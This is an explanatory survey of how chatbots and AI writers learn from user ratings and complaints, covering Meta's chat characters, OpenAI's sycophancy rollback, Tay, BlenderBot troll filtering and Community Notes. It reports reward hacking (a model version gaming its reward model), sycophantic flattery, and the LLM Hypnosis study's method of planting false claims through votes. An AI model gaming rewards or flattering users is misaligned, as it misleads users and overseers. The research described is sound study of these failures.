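The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model for users' conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On Meta's internal conversations, the figure was 43.7%. Version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model without writing replies that people liked more, and it also used far more emojis.

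Nie and colleagues now treat an unusually high score as a warning. They aim for a new version to win about 60% of these comparisons, and no more than 65%, and they watch for disagreement between the two reward models. The next three versions increased engagement again. The limit is based on one product and one conspicuous failure, so another company would have to work out its own limit.

Meta also tested the effect of disagreement between annotators on reward models. Three annotators judged each pair of replies in a sample of users' conversations. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for an untrained model. Training largely averages out random disagreement, but not a preference for flattery that most annotators share.

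Higher engagement does not mean people are better off. A lonely person who talks to a character for three hours every night raises both of Meta's measures, and a seven-day test is too short to show whether that person later sees less of their friends. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. But the main response measures they list do not include flattery or agreement with false beliefs. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose model it was built from. Nie and colleagues accept some loss of this kind because they built the characters mainly for conversation.

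### The case for listening to users

Users still have information that annotators and automated tests lack, such as what they meant, whether they got what they needed and whether a joke suited the moment. Their feedback costs little to collect and covers situations that no test designer thought of. For example, Meta learned from live conversations that its model often answered Hindi speakers in English. After the developers collected better examples, the failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

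Ratings are more trustworthy on some subjects than on others. Users can judge whether a reply is in the right language, too long or needlessly preachy, but they are much less able to judge whether a diagnosis is accurate or praise for their own work is deserved. Using the same reward based on thumbs ratings for every subject ignores this difference.

A thumbs-down can also be more useful than a thumbs-up because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong, so staff can read the conversation and look for the fault. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right, that it was pleasant, or that the conversation was over. In April 2025, feedback from the full user population also helped OpenAI recognise within two days a problem its own tests had missed.

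After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could stop a release even if the A/B test looked good.
- The impressions of expert testers would carry more weight.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

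According to the shorter account, OpenAI would also give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the problem of regret, but feedback that arrives after three months may be about a model that is no longer in use. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several personalities, and was exploring ways to give the public more influence over ChatGPT's default behaviour. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

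Users continued to complain about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, from July to December 2025. One user deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether it contradicted itself. Because the researchers searched for words related to flattery, the posts can't be used to measure how common the problem was or whether it had become rarer. Users' memories are also not always reliable. One remembered the April version as objective and those after May as too agreeable, roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

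Noshin and colleagues found that users who were isolated, traumatised or struggling with their mental health often sought supportive replies, and the researchers argue against eliminating such replies altogether. Other users warned that the same people were most at risk of becoming dependent on the chatbot. A reward computed from thumbs-up ratings treats a rating the same way whether the user has found comfort or is becoming dependent.

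## Chatbots taught by the public: noise and sabotage

The users who gave ChatGPT's flattering replies a thumbs-up were probably sincere, but other people try to make chatbots misbehave. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised that week in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, who he said had exploited a vulnerability. He did not describe the vulnerability.

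Lee's post does not explain how Tay learned from conversations, so it does not establish the common description of Tay as a model that trolls trained to be racist. Some of Tay's offensive messages were sentences that users had told it to repeat, which a program can do without learning anything. But Tay also wrote offensive replies of its own, and Microsoft had advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The attack may have changed Tay's weights, added phrases to a store that it reused, or only filled the context of particular conversations.

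An operator can easily fix repetition by switching off a command, but bad training can affect every user until somebody restores an earlier checkpoint or retrains the model.

Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice had been running in China without a similar scandal. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the two chatbots as a sign that trolls behave differently in different places, so the best defence may differ too.

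### Ratings, comments and corrections

Ju and colleagues worked at Meta, which opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. In a related Meta study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback as training data. Crowd workers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway. All the chatbots except one older model could search the internet.

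After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory and, if not, described the problem in their own words. The worker also chose an error type and supplied the matching correction:

- If the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, the worker wrote a better query.
- If it had overlooked a useful search result, the worker marked the relevant passage.
- For any other problem, the worker wrote a better reply.

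The software then used the correction to continue the conversation, so one bad reply did not end the task. The researchers collected more than 210,000 messages this way and used the feedback to change the weights of two models, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. The table shows the share of the retrained models' replies that had no problem in new test conversations.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
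|---|---:|---:|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Error types with corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Error types with corrections, plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Feedback that identified the type of error helped more than any other single kind, because each correction could train the part of the system that had failed. It outperformed better replies alone by 4.5 percentage points for SeeKeR and 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR picks out the relevant information in a separate step before it writes a reply, so corrections can train that step directly.

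The yes-or-no figures come from a method called Director, which gives the model a second output. For each possible next word, the first output estimates how likely the word is, and the second estimates how likely it is to belong to a satisfactory reply. The model combines the two estimates as it writes. Director raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies, but workers' average rating of the whole conversation barely changed, from 3.09 to 3.07 out of 5.

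Xu and colleagues also ran a second round of training on conversations with the improved models. Scores for similarity to reference answers rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 100, but the researchers did not report a human evaluation of this version. BlenderBot 3, a model about 60 times larger, gave good replies 64.8% of the time after training on feedback about the smaller models. It had also trained on other conversations, so this result can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

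The main limitation is that these users were paid to fill in a form after every reply. Xu and colleagues expect that asking the public for such detailed feedback, the most useful kind in the study, would drive people away.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Crowd workers judged 31% of the public's messages to BlenderBot 3 to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. Ju and colleagues wanted to know how a model could learn from the helpful users and ignore the rest.

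They tested this with a small classifier that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Its 200 training messages came from simulated users, who contributed about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls of various kinds.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on all the other parts and used it to predict the labels. They could then discard labels that disagreed with the predictions, everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or both. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean test messages.

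| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who send subtle unsafe messages labelled safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A troll's labels are evidence about the troll's other labels, so it helps to judge them together. One version of the method adjusts each label's score according to the average for the user's other labels. Suppose the checking model gives a label a 60% chance of being right. With equal weighting, the label scores 75% if the user's other labels average 90%, and 40% if they average 20%. The software discards labels that score too low, so it may keep a label from one user and discard the same label from another.

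Every filter in the table made the classifier worse under the last type of attack. Ju and colleagues suggest that the checking model had no correctly labelled examples of these subtle messages, so it couldn't recognise the false labels.

The filters also removed honest contributions. When trolls flipped labels, the combined filter caught 83% of the examples it was meant to remove, but 46% of what it removed should have been kept. Filtering still improved the result because half of the users were trolls. With no trolls, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

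On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations, considering each user's overall behaviour again worked better than considering each message alone. The test only covered finding bad messages, because the users had not labelled anything. Neither Meta study retrained BlenderBot 3 on feedback from the public, so neither shows how the model would have changed if it had kept learning from these users for months.

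### Turning complaints into training pairs

Language models can now infer what was wrong with a reply from the user's next message, without the user filling in a form. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called RL from Human Interaction. It used WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations in which Qiu and colleagues had looked for a loss of variety. About 27% of users' messages tried a request again with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?", while only 1.25% were praise.

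In the first of two methods, a model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply based on the user's complaint. The rewrite and the original form a training pair, with the rewrite as the preferred one. A reward model discards rewrites that score worse than the original, and another filter removes low-quality pairs. Training also includes a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model writes from their earlier conversations.

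The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It adjusts the weights to increase:

log σ(*β*[log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ is the original reply, *π* is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and *π*₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it. The constant *β* controls how strongly the model reacts to each preference. At first the two models are identical, so σ is 0.5. With *β* = 1, if training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, σ rises to 0.8. Widening the gap further brings smaller and smaller gains.

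In the second method, which doesn't need a complaint, the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using the description of the user's tastes. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair. If a user's history shows that they like statistics, replies with statistics score higher.

Jin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and had a stronger model compare its replies with ChatGPT's original replies to the same users. The small model's replies won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. When the researchers made the rewrites without using the complaint or the earlier reply, training on them still raised the win rate to 46.3%. So about 70% of the gain did not depend on what users said in their feedback.

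Ten people also compared replies from the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained ones 73% to 74% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much the complaints themselves helped, either. Without filtering, the first method gained only 2.5 points. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

The experiments changed the model's weights, but they used a fixed set of old conversations. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training data with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint about the original reply may not always have fitted the replacement. They expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they did not test one.

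### An agent that trains on the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in March 2026, that trains while people use it. It works with OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. The agent sends its requests to a model on a server, which also receives the user's next message.

Suppose the agent edits a file and the user replies, "You should have checked the file first." A judge model reads the action and the reply and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority vote becomes a reward. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it also condenses that correction into a hint.

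The system adds the hint to the original request and uses the same model to calculate how probable each word of its earlier response would have been with the hint. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities, so that next time it behaves as if it had already received the hint. This is similar to the text-game experiment, in which researchers trained a model to do without its own notes. A message like "thanks, looks good" yields a reward but no hint.

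A bad hint could push the model far in the wrong direction, so the designers added two safeguards. If the judge produces several hints, the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely words the least. It also limits how much of a hint's effect on any word it counts. For instance, if a hint reduces a word's probability from 40% to 10%, the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 1.39, but the system counts this as a fall of 1.

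The weights change after every 16 training samples. The model keeps answering while training runs and switches to the new weights at set points. As with AgiBot's robots, this leaves little time to check each update.

The researchers tested this with three simulated users who worked on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The student's goal shows that a user's approval can reward behaviour other people would object to. The table shows how many sessions it took before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row.

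| User | One model trained by all three | A separate model for each | A separate memory for each (Mem0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

When each user had their own model, changing the weights was on average no faster than saving notes and adding them to the model's context. Notes are also easier for users to read and delete, although they take up space in every request. Changing the weights was clearly faster only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues think this is because the three goals are related. The shared model may also have received more training data in the same number of sessions per user.

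Sharing worked here because the users' wishes were compatible. The task itself showed whether the model should do homework or mark it. If two students sent the same request and one wanted numbered lists while the other hated them, shared weights alone could not satisfy both. Sharing also lets bad feedback spread, since a user who teaches a personal agent nonsense spoils only that agent, but the same feedback to a shared model can affect everyone.

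### Two studies that disagree about complaints

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion than Jin and colleagues about similar data. They used WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. They trained models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. The results were mixed, partly because some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules.

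The researchers then looked at what the complaints said. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new reply to each request that had led to a complaint, either using the complaint or from scratch. They then trained two small models to imitate these replies, using 20,000 conversations each time.

Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, it lowered the score in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with complaints and 51.7 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

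Their automatic detector may also have added noise. In conversations that people had fully labelled, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the tests are at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert four kinds of error, such as replacing "only if true" with "only if false". Other models then tried to repair the answers with or without feedback. They also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

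A strong model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it was given the real complaint and 70% when it wasn't. A weaker model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without. The researchers then took the cases where only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a judge model choose between the two replies. The judge preferred the reply that fixed the problem in only 34% of the strong model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. The remaining cases included ties.

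The judge did better with the inserted errors, choosing correctly in 55% and 81% of cases, so "can not detect" is too strong. The strong model also repaired 86% of the inserted errors without any feedback. But the result weakens one part of the 2025 study, in which Liu and colleagues compared replies written with and without complaints and relied on a reward model to choose the better one.

The figures for real complaints may be unreliable, because another model judged whether each reply had fixed the problem, and on these complaints it agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for real complaints, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors. The test also favours feedback, because a model that has read a complaint is more likely to address it.

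The two studies also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the feedback in the model's context and asked it to repair one reply, without changing any weights. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the repairs and tested it on other people's questions. A complaint can be very useful for repairing one reply but still make poor training data. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it must be vegan, a model shouldn't learn that every pasta recipe must be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter for this problem, and it judged only 48% of the real complaints to be relevant to all users.

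This may also help explain why Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat. They filtered the rewrites, described each user's tastes in the training data, and tested the model on the later conversations of real users. They also found that DPO, which also trains on the rejected reply, worked better than imitation, the method Liu and colleagues used for their rewrites. A fair test would involve training a model on complaints that apply to everyone and having people who know the right answers judge the results. None of the three studies does this.

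### Who complains and who stays silent

Conversations supply far more feedback than a rating button, but it comes from an unusual group, people who failed to get what they wanted and were willing to try again. Beyond the fifth turn, 83% of the messages in WildChat were repeat attempts at a request, with feedback. The average conversation was 2.5 turns long, so most people never got that far. Someone who gets a good answer may leave without giving feedback, and so may someone who gives up.

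WildChat gave users free access in return for their conversations. LMSYS users often want to find a model's limits rather than get work done. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only English conversations. A model trained on any of these collections will learn little from people who would never share a conversation about their health or job.

Users who do give feedback want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative replies and 36% preferred short ones. About 85% wanted a serious tone and 5% a casual one. A shared model that learns only the most common preference will write replies that are too long for more than a third of users.

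### False claims planted with votes

Users can also vote dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested whether one ordinary user could plant false information in a model that many people share. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. The attacker tried to teach the model claims about invented animals, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

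The researchers report that a few hundred interactions were enough for the attack to work. The model repeated the false claims in settings very different from those where the attacker had voted, and its general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The attack worked with both DPO and KTO, the method for single good or bad ratings that Williams and colleagues used in their manipulation experiments.

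To find the maximum effect, they also put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a company that runs only general tests before a release could easily miss this damage.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small model, and a second model of similar size as a check. In the tests with invented animals, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were false. The honest examples came from a public dataset, not from a chatbot's users. The experiments did not test any company's product, and companies may filter ratings or combine them with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta do.

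In a product with a million ratings, 200 false ones would be only 0.02% of the total, which might make the attack much weaker. But Hillel and colleagues cite research on other kinds of data poisoning in which the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. If that also holds for votes, a larger honest crowd would offer less protection than it seems to. On an obscure subject, there may be no honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

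### Defences and honest minorities

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings the system accepts from one person on one subject. With a limit of five, someone would need 40 accounts to submit 200 ratings. But if a specialist in a rare disease corrected the chatbot 50 times, the system would also reject 45 of those corrections, which may be the best feedback it receives on that disease.

Filtering out suspicious users has a similar cost, because the software measures disagreement and can't see the reason for it. Suppose it ignores anyone who disagrees with the checking model on more than three of ten ratings:

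| User | Chance of disagreeing on each rating | Chance of exclusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical honest user | 10% | 1% |
| Honest user with a minority view | 40% | 62% |
| Troll who sabotages only some ratings | 20% | 12% |
| Troll who flips most labels | 80% | 99.9% |

The filter catches obvious trolls, but it excludes honest dissenters about five times as often as it excludes occasional saboteurs. JPMorgan's trust scores for email labels could exclude reliable colleagues in the same way, but a small team can ask a colleague what they meant.

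Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct for unreliable feedback instead of discarding people. Their method uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate two error rates for each reply. The first, *μ*, is the chance that a reply which deserves a like gets a dislike, and the second, *ν*, is the chance of the opposite mistake. If *r* is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, the corrected value is:

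(*r* − *ν*) / (1 − *μ* − *ν*)

Suppose *μ* is 10% and *ν* is 30%. A like then counts as 1.17 and a dislike as −0.5. A good reply gets likes 90% of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1. A bad reply gets likes 30% of the time, so its average is 0. The errors cancel if the estimated rates are right and add up to less than 100%.

The method estimates the rates by adjusting them until the corrected feedback resembles the trusted labels on similar texts. Pan and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier ways of handling noisy feedback, but they designed it for noise rather than a planned attack. If the trusted set contains nothing about an obscure subject, it offers little help in recognising false votes on that subject.

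It also matters who supplies the trusted labels. Pan and colleagues give an example of two suitable replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They treat the practical reply as the true preference and count people who choose sympathy as a source of noise. The method would correct these people's votes towards the opposite view, even though they made no mistake.

Developers could reduce this problem by treating facts and tastes differently. If a cluster of votes supports an unfamiliar factual claim, someone can check it against a reliable source before training on it, however many people voted for it. The specialist's corrections would then be kept if they were accurate. Tastes can't be checked this way, but a shared model doesn't need to settle them. It can keep each user's preferences in its context, so that one person gets sympathy and another gets practical advice.

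## Community Notes: volunteer raters and AI writers

People's politics affect which corrections they will accept, even on factual questions such as whether an election video is genuine. Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme on the social network X, therefore looks for corrections that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Volunteers wrote all the notes until 2025, when X allowed AI systems to write them too. Volunteers still do all the rating. Their ratings determine which AI-written notes the public sees, and developers could also use the ratings to train the models that write the notes.

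### How a note gets published

New volunteers start by rating other people's notes, and they earn the right to write their own by rating enough of them accurately. A writer who sees a misleading post proposes a short correction with a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

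predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater intercept. It is high for people who approve of most notes and low for people who approve of few.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater factor, which describes the person's viewpoint. In practice, negative values go with left-leaning rating habits and positive values with right-leaning ones.
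- *f*ₙ is the note factor, which describes the viewpoint the note appeals to. If both factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating.
- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, or the approval left over once the other terms have explained what they can. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

The software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as well as possible. It therefore keeps retraining the scoring model on volunteers' ratings, whether people or AI wrote the notes.

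X publishes a note if its score meets a threshold, which is 0.4 according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. Notes with clearly bad ratings get a "not helpful" verdict, and the rest stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings". *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes an additional filter that keeps a note in this queue if its early ratings split sharply along political lines, even when most raters like it.

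In November 2025, X began testing a new scoring method for notes. In comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked the new method to complaints that notes appear too slowly.

### Equal weight for two camps

Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Fifteen belong to one political camp and five to the other.

| | Approval in the camp of 15 | Approval in the camp of 5 | Approval overall | Average of the two camps |
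|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Note A | 14 (93%) | 1 (20%) | 75% | 57% |
| Note B | 11 (73%) | 4 (80%) | 75% | 77% |

Simple majority voting can't separate the notes, because 15 people approve of each. Giving the camps equal weight puts note B well ahead.

The formula produces the same result if everyone in the larger camp has a rater factor of +1, everyone in the smaller camp has −1, and nobody is unusually generous or strict. For note A, the best fit is *μ* + *i*ₙ = 0.57 with a note factor of 0.37. Adding the factor gives 0.93 for the larger camp, and subtracting it gives 0.20 for the smaller one. For note B, *μ* + *i*ₙ is 0.77 and the note factor is close to zero. If *μ* is 0.3, note A scores 0.27 and note B scores 0.47, so only note B passes the threshold of 0.4.

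The real model infers people's viewpoints from how they rated many other notes, instead of being given the camp each person belongs to. It places these viewpoints on a scale, so it can represent moderates. It also includes a rater intercept, which corrects for people who approve of almost everything.

The model also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. Suppose a note's ratings point to a score of 0.5, and the pull is as strong as five ratings. With five ratings the note scores 0.25, and with 50 it scores 0.45. This stops X from publishing a note just because a handful of people liked it, but it puts late notes at a disadvantage, since they have less time to collect ratings.

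The rater factor mostly captures the split between left and right. Agreement between doctors and patients, or between people in two countries, gets no extra weight unless the two groups also divide along left-right lines. A specialist who knows that both political camps are wrong has no more influence than any other rater.

Balancing the camps doesn't protect a note from organised voting, either. If ten more people from the larger camp reject note B, its approval in that camp falls from 73% to 44% and its score from 0.47 to 0.32. X would no longer show it, although the smaller camp still likes it.

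The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, describes in the Columbia Journalism Review a case in which an appeal for votes may have led a note to lose its helpful status. The note corrected an unsupported claim by an account called Shadow of Ezra that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. About three hours later, raters had found the note helpful. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote the note down, and it lost its status after about a day. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused this, but the Tow Center found at least 20 other appeals by this channel and another. X has since added a check that compares a note's score with its score from randomly sampled raters, which should make such campaigns harder.

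### Training a writer on predicted raters

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the ratings to train language models to write better notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

Volunteers can't rate every draft, so a reward model would learn from past ratings how different types of people are likely to rate a note. For each draft, the software would simulate ratings from people with different viewpoints, combine them into an expected note intercept, and use that as the reward. RL would then change the writing model's weights to make it produce more drafts with high expected intercepts.

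With the numbers from the earlier example, a draft with predicted approval of 93% in one camp and 20% in the other would score lower than one with 73% and 80%. Ordinary training on human preferences often uses a small group of labellers and would not distinguish between drafts in this way unless a developer built that in.

The reward is accurate only if the predictions are. Suppose the reward model overestimates by 20 percentage points one camp's approval of notes that quote official statistics. With equal weights, such notes would receive 0.1 too much reward, and training would produce more of them whether or not they convinced anyone. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters had this kind of problem. Fresh ratings would reveal the error, but only after X had shown the new notes to volunteers.

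Li and colleagues also expect a model trained only on this reward to settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest giving extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research, and learning from notes by human writers. Other safeguards in the proposal concern the raters:

- Only people would rate notes, and X would try to make sure that each account belongs to a different person.
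- X would limit the influence of any one account and look for coordinated voting.
- Two AI systems could debate a note, with one attacking its sources and reasoning and the other defending it, before a person gives a verdict.
- Software could group nearly identical drafts and show raters only a few that differ.

The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test RLCF.

### What the ratings change today

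X began admitting AI writers in July 2025, and their notes first appear in the public data in September. Outside developers can build a writer and connect it to X. Social Media Today reported at the launch that developers could build bots that specialise in particular subjects.

A typical AI writer gets a list from X of posts on which users have requested a note. It searches for evidence, decides whether a correction is justified and writes a draft. According to X's developer documentation, it can have the draft evaluated before submitting it, and X limits daily requests. X labels the note as written by AI, and volunteers rate it under the same rules as any other note.

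Ratings also determine how much each AI writer can do. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an admission test that checks, among other things, that recent notes have working links and contain no harassment. After that, a writer's quota depends on how often raters approve its notes, and the best writers can choose from larger collections of posts. Good writers therefore produce a growing share of the notes without anyone changing a model's weights.

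An AI writer's operator may also change the writer in response to the ratings. Purnell cites Nathan Young, who says that the first version of his bot wrote far too many mediocre notes and that he improved it with a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. Such a filter changes the software around the language model and needn't change the model itself.

X also has its own open-source writer, Community Writer. Miller and colleagues list a "Notable Post Model", several "rejectors" and a "Deletion Model" among the parts that save raters' time, and the published software includes prompts and code for training models. Past ratings can therefore affect the weights of supporting models that help select posts or drafts. RLCF would also train the language model that writes the notes. None of these accounts describes a writer trained this way.

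Collaborative Notes, which X began testing in February 2026, gives people more direct influence over an AI's text. When a qualified volunteer requests a note, X's Grok model writes a draft, and other volunteers rate it or suggest changes. For example, if the draft says that a flood photograph is old, a volunteer might supply a link to the original newspaper page. The system replaces the draft if it judges the new version a meaningful improvement. According to *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026), people whose suggestions lead to an update are notified and can find out whether X used their idea and why.

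At first, only volunteers with "top writer" status could request these notes, and only on posts in English. X later opened both requests and suggestions to more people.

Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described the feature to *Engadget* as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". The software takes a suggestion into account when it rewrites the note in question, according to X's description in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). X's statements there don't show that the suggestion also changes Grok's weights, so for now it is best treated as feedback in context and as proposed training data. Grok may therefore correct a mistake in one note and repeat it in the next.

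### A success rate of 88.8%

Purnell studied 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes heavy regulation of such schemes. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the notes.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown to the public | 5,673 (18.0%) | 35,118 (8.9%) |
| Rejected as not helpful | 718 (2.3%) | 16,130 (4.1%) |
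| Without a verdict | 25,073 (79.7%) | 341,203 (86.9%) |
| Shown, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The last row is the study's main result, which Purnell calls the "verdict success rate". It leaves out four fifths of the AI notes and an even larger share of the human ones. Purnell argues that counting these notes as failures would be unfair, because an excellent note may be stuck in the queue if too few people have looked at it.

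That argument works for notes that need more readers, but not for those blocked by the filter for polarised notes. Purnell classifies 7,040 of the 22,499 AI notes marked "needs more ratings" as short of ratings. The filter had blocked the other 15,500 or so, nearly half of everything the AI accounts wrote. Counting those as failures too would lower the AI writers' success rate from 88.8% to 26%. The scheme is meant to find notes that both camps accept, so a measure of quality shouldn't ignore the notes that divided them.

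Purnell also estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes with too few ratings would be shown if enough people rated them. This assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that got enough ratings, but people may have skipped some of them because the posts were trivial or the corrections were pointless.

The AI and human writers also worked on different material. Volunteers can write about any post, but AI writers can propose notes only where somebody has asked for one. AI writers also have to pass an admission test and keep up a good record, while the human figures include beginners. The AI writers marked the post as misleading in all of their notes, compared with 82.4% for the human writers. Purnell attributes this to a technical restriction, although X's quick-start guide for developers includes a "not misleading" option. Volunteers also wrote many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, a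 subject that AI writers rarely covered.

The AI notes had an advantage even on political posts, where X showed 15.8% of them and 5.7% of the human notes. Raters who disliked a note called it biased or argumentative 21.2% of the time when an AI had written it, compared with 33.3% when a human had.

### The same posts, with the opposite result

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoid part of the selection problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. They analyzed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

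In this comparison, X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, the reverse of the R Street result. The human rate is about twice the 8.9% that Purnell found for human notes in general. This suggests that the posts the AI writer chose were easier to correct than average, or at least attracted more raters. That would also make AI writers look better than they are in any comparison across all posts.

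Li and Bakker argue that timing put their AI writer at a disadvantage. It had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then a person had often written a note. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note, and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

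They therefore also looked at individual ratings, taking account of each rater's viewpoint. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human ones. When the researchers divided raters into three groups, the advantage was about the same on the left but only about one point on the right. Their full model predicts that strongly right-leaning raters would prefer the human notes. The claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is therefore true of the groups' averages, but it doesn't show how small the difference was on the right.

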